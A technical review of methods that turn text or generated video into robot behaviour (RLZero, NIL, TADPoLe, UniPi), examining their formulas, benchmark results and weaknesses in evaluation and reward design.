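Replacing the logarithm did no visible harm. RLZero won 82.4% of its comparisons on the language tasks with a discriminator and 83.2% without one. But both versions leave out the divergence term, so this test doesn't measure the effect of dropping it. In theory the effect is large. The best possible policy under both terms of the original divergence visits the target states in exactly the target's proportions, while the best policy under the reward alone goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there if it can.

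A small example shows the same thing for the average. Suppose three target states have the features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average is z = (0.8, 0.2), and the reward φ(s)·z for the three states is 0.80, 0.68 and 0.56. A policy that moves through all three earns an average of 0.68 per step, while one that stays in the first state earns 0.80. If all feature vectors had the same length, the middle state would score highest, but staying there would again earn more than moving through all three.

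A user who asks for a pose such as a headstand wants the agent to stay in one state. This behavior is less of a problem for running than the example suggests, because a body can't freeze in mid-stride. If the features reflect speed, the agent has to keep moving to stay close to the target.

The features also limit how precisely a reward can specify a target. A target of a few exact states needs a reward that is high there and zero nearby. A combination of 128 features usually can't produce a peak that sharp, so neighbouring states get some reward too. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls this "reward blurring" and notes that it limits spatial precision.

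### Order and velocity

If the three states in the example come in reverse order, their average is still (0.8, 0.2). The rule ignores the order of the states, so information about order survives only if the individual states already contain it.

Velocities supply some information about the order of poses. Sitting down and standing up pass through much the same poses, but the body moves down in one and up in the other. Suppose the features had a third entry for vertical speed, −0.3 while sitting down and +0.3 while standing up. The averages would be (0.8, 0.2, −0.3) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), and the model could select different policies. This is why RLZero compares stacks of frames. If the generated video runs backwards, the lookup should find different recorded moments, with the opposite velocities.

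This works only if SigLIP can distinguish the stacks, and it restores only the direction of movement at each moment. "Walk, then lie down" and "lie down, then get up and walk" differ in the transition between the two activities, but if both activities last much longer than the transition, the averages are nearly the same. The policy selected by such an average also can't track which part of the task is complete, because it acts only on the current state and a fixed z.

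### Language tasks and their judge

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 prompts, such as "do lunges" for the Walker and "bunny hop" for the Cheetah, with five random seeds each. Most of these tasks have no true reward, so they used GPT-4o to compare videos. For each seed, it received the prompt and two videos in random order, one of the method under test and one of a comparison policy, and chose the one that fitted the prompt better.

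TD3, the algorithm from the GenRL experiments, trained the comparison policy, with SigLIP's similarity between the prompt and the frames as the reward. The table also includes IQL, an offline algorithm designed to avoid overrating actions missing from the recordings. The matching return is a second measure, and higher is better.

| Method | Wins against comparison policy | Matching return |
|---|---|---|
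| TD3, image similarity (comparison policy) | – | 114.5 |
| IQL, image similarity | 51.2% | 149.0 |
| TD3, video similarity | 40.0% | 87.8 |
| IQL, video similarity | 44.8% | 118.8 |
| GenRL | 76.8% | 246.5 |
| RLZero | 83.2% | 295.1 |

The win rates suggest that imitating a generated video works better on these tasks than maximising a similarity score from recorded data. They don't show how VLM-RM, with a larger encoder and new training in the simulator, would have compared.

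RLZero's lead over GenRL is less certain. RLZero won 104 of its 125 comparisons and GenRL won 96, a difference that could be due to chance, and the two systems were never compared directly. But once pretraining is complete, RLZero takes seconds where GenRL takes hours, so it would be more practical even if the two performed equally well. RLZero spends most of its 25 seconds searching the recordings for matching frames, which a specialised database could speed up.

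A win also doesn't mean that the agent did what the prompt asked. GPT-4o had to choose A or B and could not answer that both videos failed, so a poor cartwheel can win against a worse one. It received only every eighth frame from the first part of a 1,000-step episode. The paper says it used 64 frames, which would cover 512 steps, but gives the length covered as 256. Either way, a collapse after step 512 would not affect the result. Sikchi and colleagues justify using GPT-4o as the judge by citing earlier research in which such models' judgements correlated with people's at up to 79.3%, but they did not check it against human raters on their own videos.

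The prompts may have favoured systems based on the video generator, because Sikchi and colleagues considered what the generator could plausibly draw when they designed the tasks. They show failed videos for "kick" with the Walker and "frontroll" with the Cheetah, and neither prompt is among the 25. The choice of prompts probably raises the scores of both RLZero and GenRL relative to the similarity-based methods, but it doesn't explain the difference between RLZero and GenRL, which share the generator's design.

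A more basic problem with the matching return is that it scores every method by how closely its behaviour resembles the states RLZero retrieved. To compute it, the researchers train a discriminator to distinguish those states from the rest of the recordings. The similarity-based methods never received this target, and GenRL imitates the generated video without the lookup. The measure can show whether RLZero's chosen policy imitates its target, but not which method followed the prompt best, because a mistake in the retrieved states becomes part of the scoring.

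Matching return and GPT-4o's preference disagree on some tasks. For lunges with the Stickman, the comparison policy had a higher matching return than RLZero, 249.7 against 191.4, yet GPT-4o chose RLZero all five times. RLZero can also match its own target poorly. When the Cheetah had to lie down, RLZero scored 202.7 on that target, about the same as the comparison policy, while GenRL scored 468.5.

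The researchers also tried a third measure, InternVideo2's similarity between the prompt and a video of the resulting behaviour, but found it unreliable. IQL with video similarity averaged slightly higher on it than RLZero (0.936 against 0.933), yet won only 44.8% of its comparisons. Behaviour that had little to do with the prompt often scored highly. The encoder's eight-frame limit and the modality gap may both have contributed.

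The choice of pretrained policies mattered more than the choice between RLZero and GenRL. On 19 of the tasks, RLZero won 84.2% of comparisons when it used forward-backward features and 71.6% when it used proto successor measures, another type of behaviour foundation model. For the prompt to run like a human, it won five comparisons with forward-backward features and two with proto successor measures. Everything before the final step was the same, so an adequate video still produces poor behaviour if the pretrained set contains no good policy for it.

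### Replacing or removing the generated video

A user can supply a video clip instead of a sentence, because the lookup works with any video that SigLIP can match to the agent's recordings. Sikchi and colleagues tried 17 clips from YouTube and AI video generators, ten with the Stickman and seven with a three-dimensional humanoid. For one clip, the humanoid had to imitate a cat doing a handstand. For the humanoid, they used an existing behaviour foundation model whose pretraining included recordings of human motion.

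The baseline was SMODICE, an imitation method that trains a new policy for each clip on the same retrieved states that RLZero uses. GPT-4o compared both results with the original clip and chose RLZero in 80% of the Stickman comparisons and 100% of the humanoid ones. But SMODICE won most comparisons on the Stickman clips of a backflip position and the downward-facing dog yoga pose. All ten Stickman descriptions name a position, such as a plank or the splits, so these clips hardly test whether the agent can follow a sequence.

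Sikchi and colleagues also tried a version without the video. They ran the pretrained policies with random vectors z, cut the results into short clips, embedded each clip with InternVideo2, and calculated its z by the averaging rule. They then trained a small network to predict this calculated z from the embedding. They did not use the original random z as the label because different vectors can lead to the same behaviour, so one clip could have several correct answers. At test time, GenRL's aligner moves the prompt's embedding towards the video embeddings, and the network outputs z directly.

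On the Walker's seven tasks, this direct version won 65.7% of comparisons with the TD3 policy, while the version with generated frames won 91.4%. The gap varied widely between tasks. Both versions won all five comparisons for lying down and for lunges, and the direct one did slightly better at cartwheels. But for running like a human, the direct version won only one comparison, while the full system won all five. This may be because randomly chosen policies rarely run in a recognisable way, which would leave the network few good examples to learn from, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Without the frames, the user also can't notice a misread prompt before the agent moves.

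### An exact match to the wrong target

RLZero's visible failures occur before the agent acts. The generator, with only 43 million parameters, often produced the wrong movement for complex prompts and was sensitive to wording. The lookup sometimes matched the background of an image instead of the body. It also mismatched similar-looking body parts. The Walker's head and legs differ only slightly in width, so the retrieved state can have the head where a leg should be.

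These failures bear on Sikchi and colleagues' claim that imitation avoids reward hacking because it has a unique solution. The claim is partly convincing because SigLIP isn't used while the policies learn, so no agent can discover through practice that hovering beside an object raises its score.

But the target can be wrong. If the user asks for a kick and the generator draws someone standing, a policy that stands still may match the target exactly. The KL divergence would then be zero even though the policy never kicks, and a discriminator trained on that target would also give the policy a high score. As with GenRL, the user can catch the error by looking at the frames, if it is visible at that resolution.

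The lookup also involves a small optimisation. It searches millions of recorded moments for the one with the highest similarity, and a moment can rank first because SigLIP scores it too highly. The search can't create new images to exploit this error, as a learning agent could, but it can select the most misleading recorded one, as the matches to the background show.

The averaging rule also fails to preserve the uniqueness that the argument relies on. A target that spends half its time at (1, 0) and half at (0.6, 0.4) has the same average as the three states in the earlier example, and so does a target that stays at (0.8, 0.2) throughout. The rule assigns all these targets the same policy, although their distributions differ. That policy maximises the reward φ(s)·z, and it may collect more of it by doing something other than imitating the video. Sikchi and colleagues have removed one opportunity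 for reward hacking, the image encoder, but matching an average guarantees less than matching a distribution.

### Prompts that change over time

Research since RLZero has applied behaviour foundation models to physical robots and begun to connect them more closely to language. *BFM-Zero* (2025) used the forward-backward method to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which recovered from strong pushes and followed motions, goals and reward functions without retraining. The model doesn't take sentences as prompts.

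To follow a motion, these models use a vector that changes as the robot moves. *CrossBFM* (2026), which transfers such a model between different humanoid bodies, gives the rule as

$$z_t=\mathrm{proj}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\varphi(s_i)\Big)$$

where H is the number of steps to look ahead and proj scales the result to a fixed length. This restores the order that a single average discards. With the three states from before and a window of two, the averages before scaling are (0.9, 0.1) and then (0.7, 0.3). If the states come in reverse, so do the averages.

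In *Plan, Don't Pose*, Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) generate such a sequence from text with Text2BFM, a system that leaves the pretrained policies unchanged. The system first calculates the changing vectors for recorded human motions, compresses each sequence into a shorter code, and aligns the code with the motion's caption. A second network then learns to generate codes from text, and a decoder turns them back into vectors for the policy. This avoids RLZero's video generator and image search, but it requires captioned motions (one of the two datasets has 14,616 motions with 44,970 descriptions). It therefore loses RLZero's main advantage, which is that nobody has to label behaviour in the agent's own domain.

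Shvetsov and colleagues tested averaging by replacing the compressed sequence with a single average. The gap between generated and real motions, measured by FID, rose from 1.172 to 2.373, and the share of motions whose correct caption ranked among the three best matches fell from 0.877 to 0.786. That share was only 0.743 when they kept the full sequence without compression, so a changing vector helps only if the generator can learn to produce it.

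Long instructions remain difficult. On prompts with three stages, such as walking, turning and sitting, Text2BFM produced all stages in the right order 39.5% of the time. Splitting the prompt into clauses and generating the motion for each one separately raised this to 67.1%. With four stages, splitting raised the rate from 32.2% to 50.9%. The measurement may have favored the split version, because the researchers knew where its stages began and ended but cut the other motions into equal parts.

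Gao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Behavioral Steerability in Behavior Foundation Models*, found that adding a condition to a prompt causes similar trouble. They use "behaviour foundation model" more broadly, for nine systems that turn text, video or other inputs into humanoid movement. The six text-driven systems scored between 44 and 68 when the prompt only described a motion, and between 13 and 23 when it also set a condition such as speed or direction. Instructions to restrain a particular part of the body were the hardest. Scores rose again for prompts with several successive instructions. The published formula would not allow this if everything else stayed the same, so scores for different types of prompt may not be directly comparable. BFM-Zero was tested only with recorded trajectories as prompts, so these results are little evidence of how well a forward-backward model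 would follow text.

Even a perfect translation from text to z can't express a task that depends on information the features leave out. *BFM-Zero*'s features describe only the robot's own joints and body parts, so, as *Latent Jacobian Steer* points out, a reward for moving a cube or opening a door can't be computed from the features' inputs. RLZero's states for the Walker and the humanoid also describe only the body, and its 25 language tasks don't include the kitchen where GenRL's arm opened a microwave. If the states and features included the microwave door, the same averaging rule could in principle select a policy that opens it.

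## NIL: training a robot to imitate a generated video

RLZero answers a prompt within seconds because it chooses among policies it has already learned. NIL ("No-data Imitation Learning") needs no recordings of the robot, but it trains a new policy for every video. Albaba, Li and colleagues presented it in *NIL* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. A commercial video generator makes a video of the robot doing the task, and the robot learns to match it in a physics simulator. The researchers' main idea is that the simulator enforces physics, so the video doesn't have to obey it. This helps when the video shows a movement the robot can't make, but not when it shows a clumsy or wrong movement that the robot can make.

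### From one frame to a reference video

NIL renders the robot in its starting position in a simulator and removes the background. It gives this frame to a video diffusion model, usually Kling, with a prompt that names the robot and the skill and specifies that the camera follows the robot. After this step, NIL no longer uses the text and only compares one video with another, so the modality gap doesn't arise.

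Albaba and colleagues generate three videos for each task and keep the one that scores best on pixel error and the variance of the optical flow (the apparent motion of the pixels). Neither measure shows whether the robot in the video is doing the task described in the prompt.

### Matching the video

At each time step t the agent receives the reward

$$R_t=\zeta\,S_{v,t}+\beta\,S_{M,t}+\eta\,P_t$$

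where S_v measures how similar the two videos are, S_M measures how well the robot's outlines overlap, and P is a set of hand-written terms for smooth movement. All three weights are 1.

For both similarity terms, a segmentation model first cuts the robot out of the generated video. The simulator already knows the outline of its own robot. A pretrained video encoder, TimeSformer, then turns the latest eight frames of each cut-out video into an embedding, z^F for the generated video and z^E for the simulated one:

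$$S_{v,t}=\frac{z^F_t\cdot z^E_t}{\|z^F_t\|\,\|z^E_t\|}$$

This term is meant to capture the kind of movement. But the simulator runs at 100 frames per second, and NIL interpolates the generated video to about the same rate, so eight consecutive frames cover only 0.08 seconds, much less than one stride.

The second term compares the sets of pixels that the robot covers in the two frames, M^F and M^E:

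$$S_{M,t}=\frac{|M^F_t\cap M^E_t|}{|M^F_t\cup M^E_t|}$$

If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and 600 of them coincide, the overlap is 600/1,400, or about 0.43. This score indicates where the robot's limbs should be, which the embedding does only loosely. An outline can't show which leg is in front when one crosses the other.

Both terms compare frame t of one video with frame t of the other. GenRL searches for the best alignment between the agent's behaviour and the target, but NIL does not, so a robot that walks well but half a stride behind the video loses reward. NIL's policy observes joint positions and velocities but not the time step, which makes it harder to stay in sync with the video.

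Another weakness is that the camera follows the robot. The robot stays in the middle of the picture and the background is gone, so the images contain almost no information about whether the robot is moving forward. In principle, a robot that walked on the spot could match the video as well as one that crossed the room. With a static camera, the Unitree G1 robot's score rose from 356.9 to 396.8 out of 400, which fits this explanation. But a camera turned by 45 degrees gave 394.8, and the standard error of the original score was about 41, so the rise could also be due to chance.

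### How much of the reward people still write

For the walking tasks, the supplement to the paper gives these formulas:

| Term | Reward per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting | $-0.05(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)$ | Keeps the body from rocking |
| Turning | $e^{-\omega_z^2/0.25}$ | Keeps the robot facing one way |
| Torque | $-10^{-5}\sum_j\tau_j^2$ | Limits force at the joints |
| Joint acceleration | $-2.5\times10^{-7}\sum_j\ddot q_j^2$ | Prevents jerks |
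| Change of action | $-0.01\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Smooths the commands |
| Hips | $-0.2\sum_j\lvert q_j-q_j^0\rvert$ | Keeps the hips near default angles |
| Torso | $-0.1\,\lvert q-q^0\rvert$ | Keeps the torso near its default angle |
| Ankles | Minus the excess over the joint's limits | Protects the joints |

Here ω is the speed of rotation about each axis, τ_j the torque at joint j, q_j its angle, q_j⁰ its default angle and a_t the action. For the four-legged robot, a penalty for deviating from a level posture replaces the tilting term. Every robot also loses 200 points if it falls before the episode ends.

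Most of these terms are small, but a robot that doesn't rotate earns 1 point per step from the turning term, as much as it could earn from a perfect outline match. (The main paper says that P is never positive, but the turning term can make it so. It also lists a penalty for slipping feet that the supplement's formulas omit.) None of the terms is specific to walking, so the robot still has to get its gait from the video.

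The hand-written part is larger for the three other tasks, in which a Unitree H1 humanoid sits on a chair, hangs from a bar and balances on a board. Here Albaba and colleagues take terms from HumanoidBench, the benchmark that supplies the tasks. For balancing they use

$$P=r_{\text{stand}}+r_{\text{upright}}+r_{\text{effort}}$$

which rewards a high head and an upright body and penalises effort. The simpler version of this task, as *MVR* describes it, is to keep one's balance on an unstable board that pivots on a fixed point. An agent that maximised P alone would already be trying to do most of that. For sitting, the terms reward an upright, still posture and low effort, which says less about the task. The researchers didn't test any of the three tasks without the video, so nobody can tell how much it contributed.

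### Results on four robots

For walking, the researchers compared NIL with three imitation methods that learn from 25 motion-capture recordings per robot. The table shows average scores with standard errors.

| Robot | NIL | AMP | GAIfO | BCO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | 396.1 ± 4.1 | 393.5 ± 8.0 | 347.8 | 72.0 | 400 |
| Talos | 352.8 ± 40.2 | 231.1 ± 43.4 | 204.4 | 26.6 | 400 |
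| Unitree G1 | 356.9 ± 40.9 | 393.4 ± 17.6 | 353.1 | 21.2 | 400 |
| Unitree A1 (four legs) | 290.3 ± 6.5 | 286.9 ± 9.7 | 260.8 | 30.3 | 300 |

NIL performs about as well as AMP, the strongest baseline, without using any motion capture. The difference is at least two standard errors only on Talos, where NIL's gait still looked unnatural. On the G1, AMP's walking looked better.

On the other tasks, NIL was compared with an agent trained on a hand-designed reward function, and both succeeded every time. NIL scored 169.5 out of 200 for sitting, against the other agent's 170.3; 172.0 out of 200 for balancing, against 168.3; and 89.7 out of 100 for hanging, against 89.8. The paper's abstract claims that NIL exceeds reinforcement learning here, but its results section says that NIL matches it, which fits these scores better.

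### Scores that barely depend on the video

The researchers also trained the H1 to walk with parts of the reward removed. Their 2025 preprint compared the resulting movement with motion capture as well, a measure the final paper leaves out.

| Reward used | Walking score (higher is better) | Distance from motion capture (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 396.1 | 46.4 |
| Without hand-written terms | 382.4 | 44.9 |
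| Without outline overlap | 381.4 | 82.9 |
| Without video similarity | 387.3 | 54.3 |
| Hand-written terms only | 363.6 | 93.5 |
| Outline overlap only | 328.4 | 101.6 |
| Video similarity only | 369.6 | 56.8 |

An agent with no video reached 91% of the maximum score, although its reward included nothing for moving forward. The robot scored 328.4 with outline overlap alone, yet the caption on the project page reads "Cannot walk". The score is supposed to reflect speed and stability, but most points evidently come from something easier, probably staying upright. Every version of the agent had a reason to stay upright, because the fall penalty applied in all the experiments.

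The distance between the robot's motion and motion-capture data shows the video's effect more clearly than the headline score, which barely reflects it. Adding the video to the hand-written terms halves this distance, from 93.5 to 46.4, so the video does teach the robot how to walk. The hand-written terms do not improve this measure, and NIL reports that they mainly make the motion less jittery.

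The preprint defines video similarity as a negative distance between embeddings and the final paper defines it as a cosine, yet both report identical scores. It is therefore unclear which formula produced the scores throughout the table.

The choice of video generator also seems to matter less than one might expect. In the preprint, Albaba and colleagues report scores of 396.1 with Kling, 385.9 with Pika, 383.7 with Runway Gen-3, 370.8 with Sora and 366.5 with Stable Video Diffusion. The Stable Video Diffusion score is only 3 points above that of the agent that had no video. They also found that policies scored higher when the video looked more like a rendering of real motion capture, but they tested only five generators on one task, which is weak evidence for a trend.

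Later tests with two open models, WAN and LTX, gave mixed results. LTX scored lower than Kling on the H1 (373.7) but higher on Talos (393.6) and the G1 (394.3). Training on videos that the selection step had rejected usually lowered the score only slightly, but the worst videos lowered it from 352.8 to 312.5 for Talos and from 290.3 to 240.8 for the four-legged A1.

### TADPoLe: a diffusion model as the judge

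A diffusion model can also supply a reward without making a video. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, introduced this method as TADPoLe. It takes a frame of the agent's own behaviour, adds random noise ε₀, and asks a pretrained image generator, Stable Diffusion, to predict that noise twice, once with the prompt c and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the text's contribution, the same quantity that classifier-free guidance amplifies. TADPoLe uses its squared size as the first part of the reward:

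$$r^{\text{align}}=\|\hat\epsilon(z,c)-\hat\epsilon(z)\|^2$$

where z is the noisy frame. The reasoning is that if the frame contains something that fits the prompt, the text gives the model more to work with and changes its prediction more. The second part is positive when the text makes the prediction more accurate:

$$r^{\text{rec}}=\|\hat\epsilon(z)-\epsilon_0\|^2-\|\hat\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon_0\|^2$$

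Suppose that for one pixel the model predicts noise of 0.5 with the text and 0.3 without it. The alignment term is 0.2² = 0.04. If the true noise is 0.6, the text improved the prediction, and the second term is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If the true noise is 0.2, the text made the prediction worse, and the second term is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, but the alignment term is still 0.04.

This matters because Luo and colleagues weight the alignment term ten times as heavily, before compressing both terms with a logarithm. Their pictures show a possible problem. When a simulated dog has collapsed, the model's prediction moves toward a standing dog, so the text can change the prediction a good deal in a bad frame too. The reward distinguishes good frames from bad only at medium noise levels. With too little noise, both predictions restore the frame, and with too much, the model generates a new picture either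 way.

A single frame doesn't show speed, so for walking the researchers used a text-to-video model, which scores several consecutive frames together. Their humanoid reached a walking score of 145.6, compared with 25.5 for an agent rewarded by a CLIP-style video encoder and 275.1 for one trained on the true reward. The simulated dog scored 60.2, compared with 280.1 with the true reward. For still poses, most of 25 raters accepted TADPoLe's standing, kneeling, splits and lotus position, but rejected kneeling by an agent trained with VLM-RM's method, although Rocamonde and colleagues had taught a humanoid to kneel that way. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, and TADPoLe's ran for 2 million steps, compared with 10 million in Rocamonde and colleagues' experiment.

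On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, TADPoLe succeeded 50.6% of the time and VLM-RM 25.0%. Both also received a signal on success, and training with that signal alone averaged 60.7% on the same tasks, according to an appendix. Adding TADPoLe's reward to it therefore lowered the average, as an uncorrected similarity score did in the FuRL experiments. TADPoLe's reward did help with opening a door, where success rose from 0% to 40%.

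Luo and colleagues also warn that an agent may stand still because the reward can depend more on the noun in the prompt than on the action. Unlike GenRL and NIL, TADPoLe produces nothing that a user could check before training. But every frame TADPoLe scores comes from the simulator, so the agent never has to copy an impossible movement. Albaba and colleagues didn't compare NIL with TADPoLe.

### When the reference video is wrong

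If a generated robot glides across the floor without lifting its feet, the simulated robot can't copy it, so it learns whichever possible movement earns the most reward. For walking, this is often a decent walk. Albaba and colleagues use this to explain why Pika's videos worked well, although Pika had shown weak physical realism in other tests. But the closest possible movement may not perform the task. If the video showed a leap onto a platform that the robot can't reach, the best match might be to stand on the floor and stretch upwards.

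This protection requires a real physics simulator. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes systems in which a video model, fine-tuned on recorded actions, predicts the outcome of an action and the reward. In these systems, the video model's physical errors can affect the policy's training.

Physics can't correct a movement that is possible but bad. When NIL used an older version of Kling, the robot in the video walked with a lopsided gait, and the policy learned to do the same. The scores for the two Kling versions were similar, so someone who looked only at the scores would have missed the fault.

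Generators can also distort the body. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) gives such distortions as one reason that directly imitating generated videos is difficult. In NIL, they limit the reward. If the generated robot is 20% taller and wider than the real one, its outline has 1.44 times the area, so even a perfect pose gets an overlap of at most 1/1.44, or 0.69. The simulated robot might then gain reward by spreading its limbs to fill more of the larger outline.

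NIL reduces this risk by starting from a picture of the actual robot. The best evidence that the right body matters comes from a different kind of system. In *Morphology-Consistent Humanoid Interaction through Robot-Centric Video Synthesis*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated videos of a Unitree G1, recovered its joint angles from the frames, and had a general-purpose controller follow them on the physical robot. This method succeeded in 37.5% of trials at kicking a ball, sitting on a sofa, punching a bag and hugging a box. Adapting human movements to the robot's body succeeded in 0%, because the different proportions put hands and feet in the wrong places. Some systems repair the adapted motion before using it. *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) prompts the generator for biomechanically accurate movement, then scales the limbs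 and reduces how much the feet slide or sink into the ground.

As with RLZero, the most serious error is a video of the wrong action, and physics can't correct it if the robot's body can perform that action. Patel, Mohan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations*, where a robot arm copies the path of an object in a generated video. They found that Sora often changed the camera angle or even swapped objects partway through. Their system has GPT-4o check whether four frames from each video show the command being carried out. If they don't, the system generates another video, up to a total of five, and uses the fifth even if GPT-4o rejects it. Even if GPT-4o made no mistakes, a generator that gets a task right one time in five would fail all five attempts 33% of the time.

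NIL has no such check, and its hand-written reward terms can make the omission harder to notice. In the balancing task, these terms reward the robot for staying upright whatever the video shows, so the robot could succeed even with a useless video.

A simulator can also help find errors in generated motion. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026) first trains a policy to imitate recorded human movement, then has it attempt dances from a generator. The generator gets a higher reward when the policy can follow its dance more closely in simulation, so it learns to produce dances that a body can perform. A similar test could reject impossible videos before NIL trains on them, but it would accept a video of a robot waving even if the prompt was for a robot to sit.

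## UniPi: generating a video plan and recovering the actions

NIL trains a new policy for every generated video, whereas UniPi treats the video as a plan that a robot can carry out immediately. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed UniPi as a general method of decision making that generates a video of the task from the instruction, infers which actions would produce it, and executes them. When the robot does the wrong thing, either the video was wrong or the robot failed to reproduce a correct one. These errors need different fixes but can look the same to someone watching the robot.

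### A video model followed by an action model

Let x₀ be the current camera image, c the instruction, x₁ to x_H the future frames and a₀ to a_{H−1} the actions. UniPi's policy is

$$p(a_{0:H-1}\mid x_0,c)=\int \rho(x_{1:H}\mid x_0,c)\;\pi(a_{0:H-1}\mid x_{0:H},c)\;dx_{1:H}$$

where ρ is the video model and π the action model. The integral covers every video the generator might produce, but in practice UniPi samples one video and decodes it.

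UniPi splits the policy so that its two models can learn from different data. The video model learns from captioned videos, which don't have to include actions or even show a robot. The action model needs recordings with actions, but they don't need captions and the behaviour in them can be poor. In the first experiment, the video model learned from 200,000 videos and the action model from 20,000. The formula allows the action model to use the instruction, but the network in the experiments receives only images, so the wording can affect the robot's movements only through the video.

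The action model is an inverse dynamics model. Such a model f typically learns by minimising the squared error

$$\mathbb E\big[\|a_t-f(x_t,x_{t+1})\|^2\big]$$

on recorded transitions. UniPi's version is a small network with seven outputs, six for the positions the arm's joints should reach and one for whether the gripper should hold an object. Squared error causes trouble when the images are ambiguous, because the best prediction is then an average. If the arm hides the gripper and the frames fit "holding" (1) and "not holding" (0) equally well, the best output is 0.5. This is exactly the threshold UniPi uses, so a tiny change in the image can decide whether the robot grasps.

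### Keeping the video tied to the scene

A video plan has to start from the scene in front of the robot. Du and colleagues first tried fixing the opening frame while sampling from an ordinary text-to-video model, but the later frames drifted from it. They then trained the generator with the opening frame as an input, and attached a copy of that frame to every noisy frame during denoising to keep the surroundings consistent throughout the video.

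One model generates a coarse video plan of 10 frames spaced eight time steps apart, and a second model expands it to 20 frames spaced four steps apart. The table shows how often the robot completed instructions from the training set as the researchers added each component.

| Version | Placing a block | Placing it relative to another block |
|---|---|---|
| Without the opening frame | 13.2% | 12.4% |
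| With the opening frame as input | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| With a copy attached to every frame | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| With coarse-to-fine generation | 59.1% | 53.2% |

### New instructions, new tasks and real video

These experiments used a simulated arm and white blocks. To "put a red block right of a cyan block", the arm had to place a block in a bowl that coloured it, then move it to the position described. The researchers trained on 70% of the instructions and tested on the other 30%, which combined familiar words in new ways.

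| Method | Placing, training instructions | Relations, training instructions | Placing, new instructions | Relations, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPi | 59.1% | 53.2% | 60.1% | 46.1% |
| Behaviour cloning from joint states | 19.4% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| Behaviour cloning from images | 9.4% | 11.9% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 17.4% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Diffuser | 9.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 9.6% |

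UniPi's lead is large, but the comparison with the behaviour-cloning baselines is uneven. They follow a design with 10 million parameters, while each of UniPi's two video models has 1.7 billion. Diffuser is a fairer comparison because it uses much the same network as UniPi's video model, but generates joint movements instead of frames. It did no better than the small baselines, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Extra data may explain part of it, because many of the 200,000 videos had no recorded actions, and a method that learns actions directly can't use those. Learning from such videos is the purpose of UniPi's design.

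In a second experiment, the researchers trained UniPi on about ten tasks and tested it on three others. It put a block in a bowl in 51.6% of trials, packed an object in 75.5% and packed a pair in 45.7%. The best baseline results were 14.8%, 21.7% and 10.5%. The test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. For example, UniPi trained on packing pairs of boxes in one set of colours and was tested on the same task in another. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new colours and objects more than to new skills.

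The simulator also made grasping easy. When the contact signal was on, the nearest block attached to the gripper, so the gripper could pick it up even if the actions were slightly inaccurate.

For real scenes, Du and colleagues pretrained the generator on 14 million captioned videos and several hundred million captioned images, then fine-tuned it on robot videos from the Bridge dataset. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task was complete. It accepted 77.1% of the videos, compared with 72.6% without pretraining. No robot executed the plans, so these figures measure only the video model. A classifier that receives only the last frame also can't detect an object that jumps to its destination.

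Ko, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Act from Actionless Videos through Dense Correspondences*, later tested a UniPi-style system on 11 Meta-world tasks. It succeeded 6.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% for behaviour cloning. But its inverse dynamics model was trained on only about 15,000 labelled frames from 165 demonstrations, so this was a test with very little data.

Far more data and a much better generator didn't solve the problem either. *Veo-Act* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Veo 3.1 and trained an inverse dynamics model on 550,000 pairs of frames. A simulated robot with a 12-joint hand had to grasp objects properly. When it executed only the decoded actions, it reached the right object first in 76 of 180 trials but completed the task in just 4.

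The full system uses the video plan to approach the object, then hands control to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, for the grasp. It completed 144 of the 180 tasks, compared with 90 for π0.5 alone. On a physical robot, it completed 38 of 48, compared with 12 for π0.5. The researchers chose these settings to expose π0.5's weaknesses, such as by placing a similar object beside the target, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The results suggest that, as of 2026, a generated video is a better guide to which object to approach than to how to grasp it. Other researchers have responded by training one model to predict video and actions together.

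### Three ways to recover the actions

An inverse dynamics model has to learn how a particular robot's actions change the image. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) trained one planner for several agents in a grid world and a separate inverse dynamics model for each agent. Only some of the agents could move diagonally. If the planner generates a diagonal step for an agent that can only turn and move forward, the inverse dynamics model still has to output some action, and the behaviour becomes unpredictable. So the researchers gave the planner information about which agent it was planning for.

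Some newer inverse dynamics models use the optical flow between frames. *WoW* (2025) combines it with a masked image of the current scene. *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) uses flow alone and includes extra frames before and after each group of actions, because a robot may respond to a command late. Training either model still requires recordings with actions.

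Ko and colleagues avoid action labels by calculating the movement geometrically. Their system, AVDC, uses a depth camera to locate points xᵢ on the object in the opening frame. Optical flow then gives the position (uᵢ, vᵢ) of each point in frame t of the generated video. AVDC finds the rotation and shift T_t that best explain these positions:

$$\min_{T_t}\sum_i\big\|(u_i,v_i)-\mathrm{proj}(K\,T_t\,x_i)\big\|^2$$

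where K describes the camera and proj divides by depth to give a position in the image. Ready-made routines then choose where to grasp or push the object and move the gripper accordingly. Since AVDC needs no robot actions, it can also learn from videos of people. After training on 198 human pushing videos, it succeeded in 90% of 40 simulated robot trials.

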